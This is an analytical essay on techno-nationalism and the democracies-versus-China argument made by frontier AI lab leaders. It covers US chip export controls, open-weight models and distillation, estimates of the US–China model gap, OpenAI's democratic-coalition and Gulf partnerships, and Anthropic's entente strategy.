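# Techno-nationalism and the democracies-versus-China argument among frontier AI lab leaders

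## Terms, companies and events the argument rests on

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological lead, so technology should serve national rivalry. In AI, that rivalry is between the United States and China. Since 2024, the heads of leading American AI companies have increasingly described their work as a contest that democracies must win against an authoritarian China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of this argument, describes how the industry has used it to seek chip restrictions, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

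Patriotism is a looser idea than techno-nationalism, since an engineer can love her country and still think it makes little difference which country trains the best model. Protectionism shields home producers from foreign competitors, usually with tariffs, whereas techno-nationalist policy often hurts home producers. When the US government stops Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, from selling to Chinese customers, Nvidia loses money, and the company has called the controls "misguided". Claims about how good Chinese models are also differ from techno-nationalism, because they are measurements that may be right or wrong. Two people can agree that Chinese models are four months behind American ones and still disagree about whether the United States must hurry or has time to slow down.

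Much of this talk also includes a race narrative, the claim that both countries are racing to the same AI goal and that the winner gains lasting dominance. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The dominance would come from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. A techno-nationalist need not believe any of this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Donald Trump, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", while his colleague David Sacks still talked about winning, by which he meant that the world would run on American technology.

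### The speakers

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which he co-founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and led it until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He then became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data and held Pentagon contracts, when he took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's second inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

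Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, are companies that train the most capable general models. Altman and Amodei have both argued for a democratic coalition, a US-led group of allied states that would build, share and set rules for AI while denying key parts of it to authoritarian rivals. In Amodei's 2024 version, the entente, the coalition would first gain a decisive lead and then bargain from it. He has since also called for pacing, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

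### Chips and the controls on them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer predicts a piece of text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that labs buy very large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, and wire them together. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes the same sort of chip. The general word for this computing capacity is compute.

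Compute interests governments because it is physical and few companies can supply it. Nvidia and a couple of American rivals design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build the machines that chip factories need. Whoever controls one of these chokepoints can cut off a customer who has no other supplier. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to US chip export controls, traces them partly to AI safety researchers who saw compute as a way to prevent misuse by anyone. According to the essay, Biden administration officials had directed the idea at China by 2022.

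Under US export controls, a seller needs a licence to ship China any chip above a technical threshold set by the Commerce Department. The October 2022 rules set such a threshold for advanced AI chips and also restricted chipmaking equipment. They applied to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. A separate register, the Entity List, names companies that sellers need a licence to supply.

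Export thresholds give chip designers a reason to make chips that fall just below them. Nvidia developed the H800 for the Chinese market after the early restrictions, and Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek used the H800 for V3 and R1, the two models that made it well known. Washington revised the thresholds in 2023 and in 2024 added more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies to its lists. Nvidia had meanwhile designed the H20, another compliant chip, suited mainly to inference. In April 2025 the government blocked the H20 too, and the unsold stock cost Nvidia billions of dollars. The controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, but they have not stopped it.

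Denying China chips in this way is containment. Its rival in Washington is diffusion, which means spreading American chips and models as widely as possible so that other countries come to depend on them. (Confusingly, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a late Biden rule on where in the world advanced chips could go, was a containment measure. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.)

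### Open weights and distillation

A lab with a finished model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it refuse requests or close accounts. Or it can publish the weights, in which case anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it, and train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight releases with their fine-tuned descendants on standard tests. In every size class, the best descendants repeatedly matched or beat the original, with the largest margins among small models. An open model's score at release can therefore understate how well its fine-tuned versions will perform a few months later.

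Publishing is also irreversible. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied, and those strangers can train its safeguards away.

Developers who are short of chips or unsure of their access to American services have an obvious reason to want a model they can keep on their own machines. Jin and colleagues looked at how often, around major US policy events, developers copied language-model code repositories to build on them. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per repository for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around new export controls. The timing fits the idea that containment pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but the study establishes only an association.

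Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, discards the poor answers, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the rest. This avoids much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Labs routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions. A competitor can do it too, through ordinary paid accounts and without seeing the teacher's weights, which is why chip controls offer little protection against it. However, the student learns mostly what the developer thought to ask about, and imitation alone is a poor way to overtake the teacher. American agencies and labs accuse Chinese companies of distilling closed American models, while Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, credits its own architecture for its gains, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi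 K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek's R1

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from this document. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. Chinese policy has since leaned towards using AI across the economy, but Americans still remember the 2030 target.

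The chip controls of October 2022 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of the following month. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US government panel led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had already recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. The reasoning behind the controls changed after ChatGPT's release, as officials began to take seriously the prospect that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would keep a decisive strategic advantage. On that view, delaying China by even a year or two looked very valuable.

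DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, and published the weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts it 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a fifth as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and about a ninetieth as many as Grok 3, which xAI released a month after R1. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) recall that the release caused alarm in the United States and a brief fall in American stock markets.

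People interpreted R1 to fit the policies they already favored. Sacks said it proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had done the day R1 was released. The Cairo Review took it as evidence that the chip controls had failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that commentators had overhyped DeepSeek, and that it might come closer to the leading labs if it had unlimited compute. R1 establishes that a Chinese lab could get within about four months of the leaders using chips that the rules allowed. The case for the controls depends on comparing that result with how close DeepSeek would have come without them, which R1 doesn't show.

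### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. At the announcement, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's top open-weight model. Raschka measures a model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States in open weights.

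Raschka compares open models with closed ones. His figure also gives the gap between the two countries because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American, unless a Chinese lab has a stronger closed model it hasn't released. Other estimates are longer. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it eight months behind, whereas CFR reports that DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its own paper. Barry finds a wider gap on hacking and other cyber tasks than general tests show in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

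| Estimate by | What it compares with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber tasks only | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, average from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

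Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 looked level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI then estimates the abilities that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. The two were nearly equal on a set of competition mathematics problems (100% and 97%)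 and far apart on an unpublished programming test (78% and 44%). CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls, so it is not neutral, but the pattern is what one would expect if developers tune their models towards public tests.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The same pattern helps to explain such a small gap, since models that are half a year apart can score within a few percentage points of each other near the ceiling of an easy test.

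The best current estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by three to four months in general ability, and by perhaps twice that on cyber tasks. This is probably a lower bound, because all these comparisons use publicly available models and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But V4 cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper, open alternative.

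### Securitisation and the "AI cold war"

In securitisation, influential people recast an ordinary policy matter, such as trade or research funding, as a matter of national survival, which makes exceptional measures seem justified. Chip sales, for example, were a commercial question for most of their history, but since October 2022 they have been decided on national security grounds.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications up to 2024, along with major policy documents, to see how writers justify and attack the phrase "AI cold war". It traces the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article and separates it from milder terms that people often use interchangeably with it. The terms AI "race" and "competition" describe rivalry, while "arms race" and "cold war" securitise it, meaning that they cast the other state as a threat grave enough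 to call for exceptional measures. "Cold war" also brings in military imagery and the memory of the struggle with the Soviet Union.

A securitised threat may still be real. The writers whom He and Heeks class as sympathetic point out that most AI has both military and civilian uses, that software is harder to confine within borders than missiles, and that armed forces on both sides are spending heavily on AI. Critics reply that the cold-war framing exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and damages cooperation on research and regulation.

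The complaint that China's AI capabilities are exaggerated has held up worst. One study in the review counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, while Stanford's 2026 report counted 50 and 30, according to Caixin Global. The best Chinese models are a few months behind, so anyone who still thinks the threat is exaggerated has to base that view on what China intends to do with them or on how little a lead of a few months matters.

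## OpenAI's call for a US-led democratic coalition

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits around the world. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to tighten and extend their power. He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries to bring about the first. Within a year OpenAI had made this idea the basis of a lobbying programme and then of an offer to foreign governments, and Altman was still arguing for it in July 2026. In 2023, though, he had talked mostly about cooperation and had wanted China to take part.

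### Altman's appeals for cooperation in 2023

Altman's early public worries were about AI itself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who fears that humans could lose control of advanced AI has good reason to want a rival country's engineers working on the problem too, since a disaster that began in a Chinese lab would spread beyond China.

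Altman drew that conclusion on a world tour in mid-2023. In Seoul on 9 June he said that very powerful systems would have a global impact and so required "global cooperation", according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*. The next day he spoke by video link to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit backed by the Chinese science ministry and the city government. Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* quotes him as saying that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher". He also said that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world", and that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, "requires the best minds from around the world".

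The speech came eight months after Washington's first big chip controls. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* notes that speakers from Huawei and iFlytek, both under US sanctions, were on the same programme. Altman told the audience he hoped Chinese researchers would "make great contributions". Press estimates at the time put China one to two years behind in generative AI, and that apparent lag may have made it easier for him to ask for Chinese help.

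### Two futures and "no third option"

In the 2024 essay Altman gives two reasons to think the American lead is in danger: Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's plan to lead by 2030. Both are statements of ambition, and neither is evidence of how close anyone had come. He then says that if authoritarian governments got ahead, they would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves and "force U.S. companies and those of other nations to share user data". They would also find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build better cyberweapons.

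He doesn't explain how a lead in AI would let Beijing compel an American company to hand over data. A government also doesn't need the best model to spy on its own citizens. A six-month-old model would do, so the United States can't prevent such spying by staying ahead. The point about cyberweapons is more convincing, because attackers and defenders compete directly and the side with the better model has an edge.

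Each of Altman's two futures combines three things that can vary independently: who has the best AI, how widely other people can use it, and what governments do with it. This allows for more outcomes than he admits when he writes that "there is no third option". An American company could win and then share very little. A Chinese lab could give its work away, as DeepSeek did with R1 six months after the essay. Or neither country could have much of a lead, which is roughly the situation at the end of 2026. It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that it matters a good deal which governments have the most capable systems, and that the United States could lose its lead by neglect. But that claim leaves plenty of room for third options, and Altman proposes one himself later in the essay when he calls for an ongoing dialogue with China.

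Altman's essay barely mentions the danger he had signed a statement about the year before. It refers to safety and risk in general terms, but every specific harm it describes comes from a foreign government or movement, and none from AI that escapes its makers' control. Altman also doesn't define "democratic". In an interview with Axios the day before publication, he said that "the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world" had to win, which makes clear that he didn't mean the Democratic Party but clarifies little else.

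### The four proposals and who would pay

The first of Altman's four proposals is for American companies to harden their networks and data centres so that hackers cannot steal model weights or training data, with the government helping to develop the defences. Altman doesn't say how they would divide the cost. OpenAI would have wanted much of this anyway, to protect its own property. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) notes that the essay appeared weeks after OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, on its board's new safety and security committee. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell remarked that Altman was worried about hackers taking training data from AI companies but not about AI companies taking it from the people who made it.

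Altman's second proposal, under the slogan "Infrastructure is destiny", calls for far more data centres and power plants, and for spending on training engineers and researchers. He compares this investment to the broadband cables that kept the United States at the centre of the internet economy. He wants to use public-private partnerships, which means that taxpayers would carry some of the cost or the risk, though he gives no figure. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more to provide power, water and manufacturing. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says that Altman wants to "position the AI sector as a national champion", and that every emerging technology industry tells Washington it is essential to American power and therefore deserves a subsidy.

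The third proposal, commercial diplomacy, would cost the Treasury little. The government would clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules and decide which chips, data and code companies could keep in data centres abroad. GZERO Media took this as a call for additional export controls, but Altman more cautiously asks for "clarity" about how Washington means to apply its export controls, which a company hoping to build abroad would want whether the rules became tighter or looser. Countries that did not qualify would lose out, as would American firms that wanted to sell to them.

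Altman offers several models for the fourth proposal, new global norms, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He also suggests linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and creating a fund from which countries that kept to "democratic AI protocols" could get money for computing capacity. He doesn't say who would pay into the fund. The proposal is also in tension with the other three, because an inspection agency for AI would need China as a member, while the coalition's purpose is to stay ahead of China. Altman doesn't say which goal would take priority.

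### The March 2025 submission

By March 2025, Trump was president, DeepSeek had released R1, and the White House was collecting suggestions for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI sent a 15-page submission signed by Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. The submission mentions China or its ruling party more than 30 times but omits the talks with Beijing that Altman had proposed. It keeps only one part of his fourth proposal, a "Compact for AI" among allies, who would share capital and supply chains and compete with China's own infrastructure alliances.

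Lehane writes that people need protection both from "autocratic powers" and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep them from enjoying AI, and OpenAI bases its requests on state law on this pairing. American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI asked Washington to override state rules on the safety of frontier models. In return, companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. Lehane argues that a state can enforce its laws more easily against a company in California than against one in Hangzhou, so each new law gives the Chinese company an advantage, which he calls regulatory arbitrage. This argument has some force when anyone can download the Chinese model and ignore the law. But it applies equally to every American rule that foreigners can dodge, including federal ones, so it can't be used to distinguish good state laws from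 bad ones.

OpenAI wanted the government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Lehane writes that if Chinese developers could use everything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". But a company without fair use could still buy licences. That would take money and time, perhaps a lot of both, but it is a different problem from having no access to data, and Lehane does not estimate how far it would set American labs back. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta were already lobbying for these policies before DeepSeek became widely known, and only later used DeepSeek to justify them. DeepSeek's R1 model was therefore not the reason for the demand, though it may still be a good argument for it.

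The section on data centres gives some detail about the partnerships that the 2024 essay proposed without costing. OpenAI backed a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and government guarantees to buy computing capacity. It wanted faster permits, including a possible national security waiver from environmental review. It also wanted data centres to get priority in orders for turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industrial supplies. Much of the financial risk would therefore pass to the federal government. Electricity customers might pay too, since Lehane acknowledges that new transmission lines raise someone's bills. He urges haste, arguing that hundreds of billions of dollars are waiting for AI projects and will go to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America is slow. Six months later, an infrastructure blueprint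 from OpenAI (2025) described "democracy as a competitive advantage", on the grounds that free societies build infrastructure because people want it and markets respond. OpenAI's earlier support for government guarantees suggests that market demand alone would not be enough.

OpenAI also asked federal agencies to buy more AI and approve it faster. Vendors were waiting 12 to 18 months for their cloud software to get security clearance. One possible condition for a faster route was that the vendor's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI could easily meet that condition, but a small software company could not.

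For exports, Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of Biden's diffusion rule but letting many more countries into the top one and removing the caps on how much computing power they could buy. A country would reach Tier I by committing to "democratic AI principles" and showing that it would not let chips leak to China. Tier II would hold countries with a record of such leaks. China and a few countries aligned with it would make up Tier III and have no access to advanced American chips or to "democratic AI". A country's tier would depend mainly on its dealings with China and its promises about how it will use AI, and not on whether it holds elections.

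### OpenAI for Countries

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a very large programme of American data centres with a first campus in Abilene, Texas. On 7 May, OpenAI (2025) offered versions of it to other governments under the name OpenAI for Countries, hoping to start with ten projects. A partner country would get domestic data centres, a version of ChatGPT in its own language, and a joint fund for local start-ups. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) traces the programme back to Altman's essay and quotes Lehane as saying the world would have to choose between "democratic AI and autocratic" AI. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, was still telling a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny".

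The essay's fourth proposal would have let countries that kept to democratic rules draw on a common fund to build computing capacity, whereas under OpenAI for Countries they help pay for the data centres at home and also invest in Stargate's wider expansion. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* describes this as selling technology to countries and turning them into investors. OpenAI's security principles for the programme include the aim of keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partners would be helping to fund a coalition whose leader keeps the best equipment. They may still think it a good bargain, because few of them could train a frontier model themselves.

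OpenAI defined "democratic AI" in its March submission and repeated the definition in May with small changes. It said such AI "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles" and gave three examples: people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, a free market, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". A country with no elections could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder for such a country to meet, which is relevant because OpenAI's first partner was the United Arab Emirates.

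### The Gulf monarchies

Altman's interest in the Emirates predates his essay. Newman (2024), in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI*, reported in February 2024 that he saw the country as a place where the world could test AI rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which followed Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would invest in Stargate in the United States and become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and the project as a first step towards a "democratically powered AI network".

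MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* (2025) reports that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch rate the Emirates among the worst countries in the world for political rights, citing arbitrary detention, the repression of dissent and the lack of independent media. It also reports that some analysts expect the government to use its AI investments for surveillance. Stargate UAE's local partner is G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. According to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, the G42-backed investment vehicle MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. Saudi Arabia has no comparable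 Stargate project, but Sherwood News reports that Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, set up a $10 billion venture fund that was in talks to invest in OpenAI.

OpenAI's answer is partly geopolitical. The Gulf states will buy AI from someone, and if they build on American technology, under terms that the US government approves, they won't be building on China's. This is a serious argument for the deals, and a techno-nationalist should find it persuasive. But if a monarchy's data centre is democratic because Americans supply it, "democratic" has come to mean "allied with the United States", and the moral contrast in Altman's essay is much weaker. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* makes the harsher version of this complaint, that OpenAI claims to export freedom while it signs billion-dollar partnerships with authoritarian governments.

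The rest of the answer is a set of rules about what the models may do, and a specific case tested them in February 2026. Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were working on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government, fluent in the local dialect and possibly with limits on content. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Ordinary users would still get the global version, except where Emirati law forbids certain content. On the same day, OpenAI said in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that no deployment could be used for mass surveillance, persecution or the erosion of civic participation. In consumer ChatGPT, localisation could change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and the model would tell users whenever the law had forced it to leave something out.

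These are real commitments, and the last would inconvenience a censor. But OpenAI attaches the promises on balance and disclosure to products it supplies directly to consumers, and the version in Albergotti's report is for a government's own use. The ban on surveillance and persecution does cover that version, but outsiders would have difficulty checking compliance in a country without a free press. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI warns that powerful AI in the hands of any government can threaten "the checks and balances at the heart of democratic accountability", and the Emirates already have few of these.

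Albergotti is less worried. He expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media, because the models are unpredictable, users can often get around their restrictions with prompts, and small open models run on a phone. If he is right, Emiratis may learn more from a lightly censored ChatGPT than the monarchy would like. That would be a democratic effect of sorts, though it would come more from the technology than from the terms of the partnership.

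### The pitch in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea of talking to China. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026) reports that in February Altman described the progress of Chinese technology companies as "remarkable" and said they were near the frontier in some areas. In May, as Trump arrived in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States and including China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Such a body could be set up by connecting CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, with similar institutes abroad, which is close to what Altman had suggested in 2024. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) notes that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of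 AI.

The democracies-versus-China argument was back in the news in July. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026), citing a Business Insider report, discussed it alongside a quieter disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, which wanted tighter export controls on chips. The two companies may not be far apart on China itself. In the March 2025 submission, OpenAI's most detailed statement on the subject, Lehane asked Washington to keep the existing controls on China and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference and to the components of chips and data centres. He wanted looser controls only for other countries.

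The split over open weights is clearer. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter supporting open models, which OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google also signed, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter limits on the chips and distillation that had helped China build powerful open models, but not for a blanket ban. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questioned whether the signatories were sincere. OpenAI still sells closed models, and sixteen months earlier it had warned the White House that DeepSeek's models were a security risk in critical infrastructure. But Altman had written in his 2024 essay that open models would help win over coalition countries, so signing the letter was at least consistent with that essay.

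His position on regulation is less clear. SiliconANGLE reports that he disagreed with Amodei's case for more of it, saying that the industry would be giving up liberty for safety. Yet he had told reporters that OpenAI researchers helped shape "Pacing the Frontier", a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down. According to Axios, he talked to the White House about building such tools and wanted the government, not any one company, to decide when to use them. These positions could be consistent if he opposes rules now but wants a way to slow AI down later in an emergency. Other countries, including China, would have to slow down too, which is similar to his position in 2023.

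On 24 September Trump hosted a state dinner for Xi Jinping at the White House. The guest list reproduced in ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) includes Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass*, reports that Altman signed autographs on the way in. In his toast Xi said that America's greatness and China's rejuvenation could be "mutually reinforcing", which is more or less the third option that Altman had ruled out two years before. Executives accept White House invitations for many reasons, so Altman's attendance doesn't show that his beliefs had changed. It does show that the most vocal advocate of a coalition against authoritarian AI could dine with China's leader without causing much surprise. Amodei did not attend, but he had a separate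 dinner with Trump at the White House a few days later, which Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, took as a sign that relations between Anthropic and the administration were improving.

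## Anthropic's plan for an alliance that keeps the lead

Like Altman, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies, but he has explained in more detail how it would get ahead of China and what it should do with its lead. In the plan he published in October 2024, democracies would restrict China's supply of chips, build powerful AI first, and then bargain with everyone else from a position of strength. He has since added dates, numbers and conditions but kept the same basic order.

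### The entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning vast numbers of copies of a model that matches or beats the best human experts. He expects it to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. If anything, better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats. He therefore thinks democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His "current guess" at how to get it is what he calls an entente strategy.

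A coalition of democracies would first secure the AI supply chain, including chip factories and the machines inside them. It would then widen its lead by scaling up its own AI quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei says that even a temporary advantage would be worth having.

The coalition would next use its AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries if they support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era programme that shared US civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too would be better off if they stopped competing with the democracies, received the benefits and avoided a fight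 with a superior opponent. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

The plan depends most on its last step, which is also the vaguest. Amodei doesn't say what China would have to stop doing, or how the coalition would check that it had stopped.

In a footnote, Amodei credits the strategy to a forthcoming paper of the same name from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the Pentagon. He says the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the term to Amodei and RAND, and argues that the strategy would harm American national security. Not all RAND researchers favour it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the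 United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and they say plainly that their strategy is not meant to win a race.

### Why the number of chips matters so much

DeepSeek's R1 cast doubt on the denial part of the plan, because a Chinese lab had come close to the American leaders despite the export controls. Within days, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that R1 made the controls more important.

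His argument depends on labs reinvesting what they save. He estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, as researchers find more efficient methods. Smarter models are so valuable that labs spend the savings, and more, on training them. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview a couple of months later, he estimated that spending grows roughly tenfold a year. On those figures, a lab that can buy all the chips it wants gets about forty times as much effective computing power after a year (ten times the spending, with each dollar going four times as far). A lab with a fixed stock of chips gets only the fourfold gain. Efficiency helps both labs, but the ratio between their computing power still grows with the number of chips the first lab buys. The calculation assumes that new methods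 spread evenly, and it would underestimate the second lab if scarcity made its engineers unusually inventive.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China didn't get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the American lead might last because AI systems can help build even smarter ones. He called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these happened.

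He also answered the objection that smugglers would defeat the controls. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around a billion dollars, some bought legally and some probably smuggled. He wrote that the controls could never have stopped purchases of that size, but that hiding a hundred billion dollars' worth of chips is much harder.

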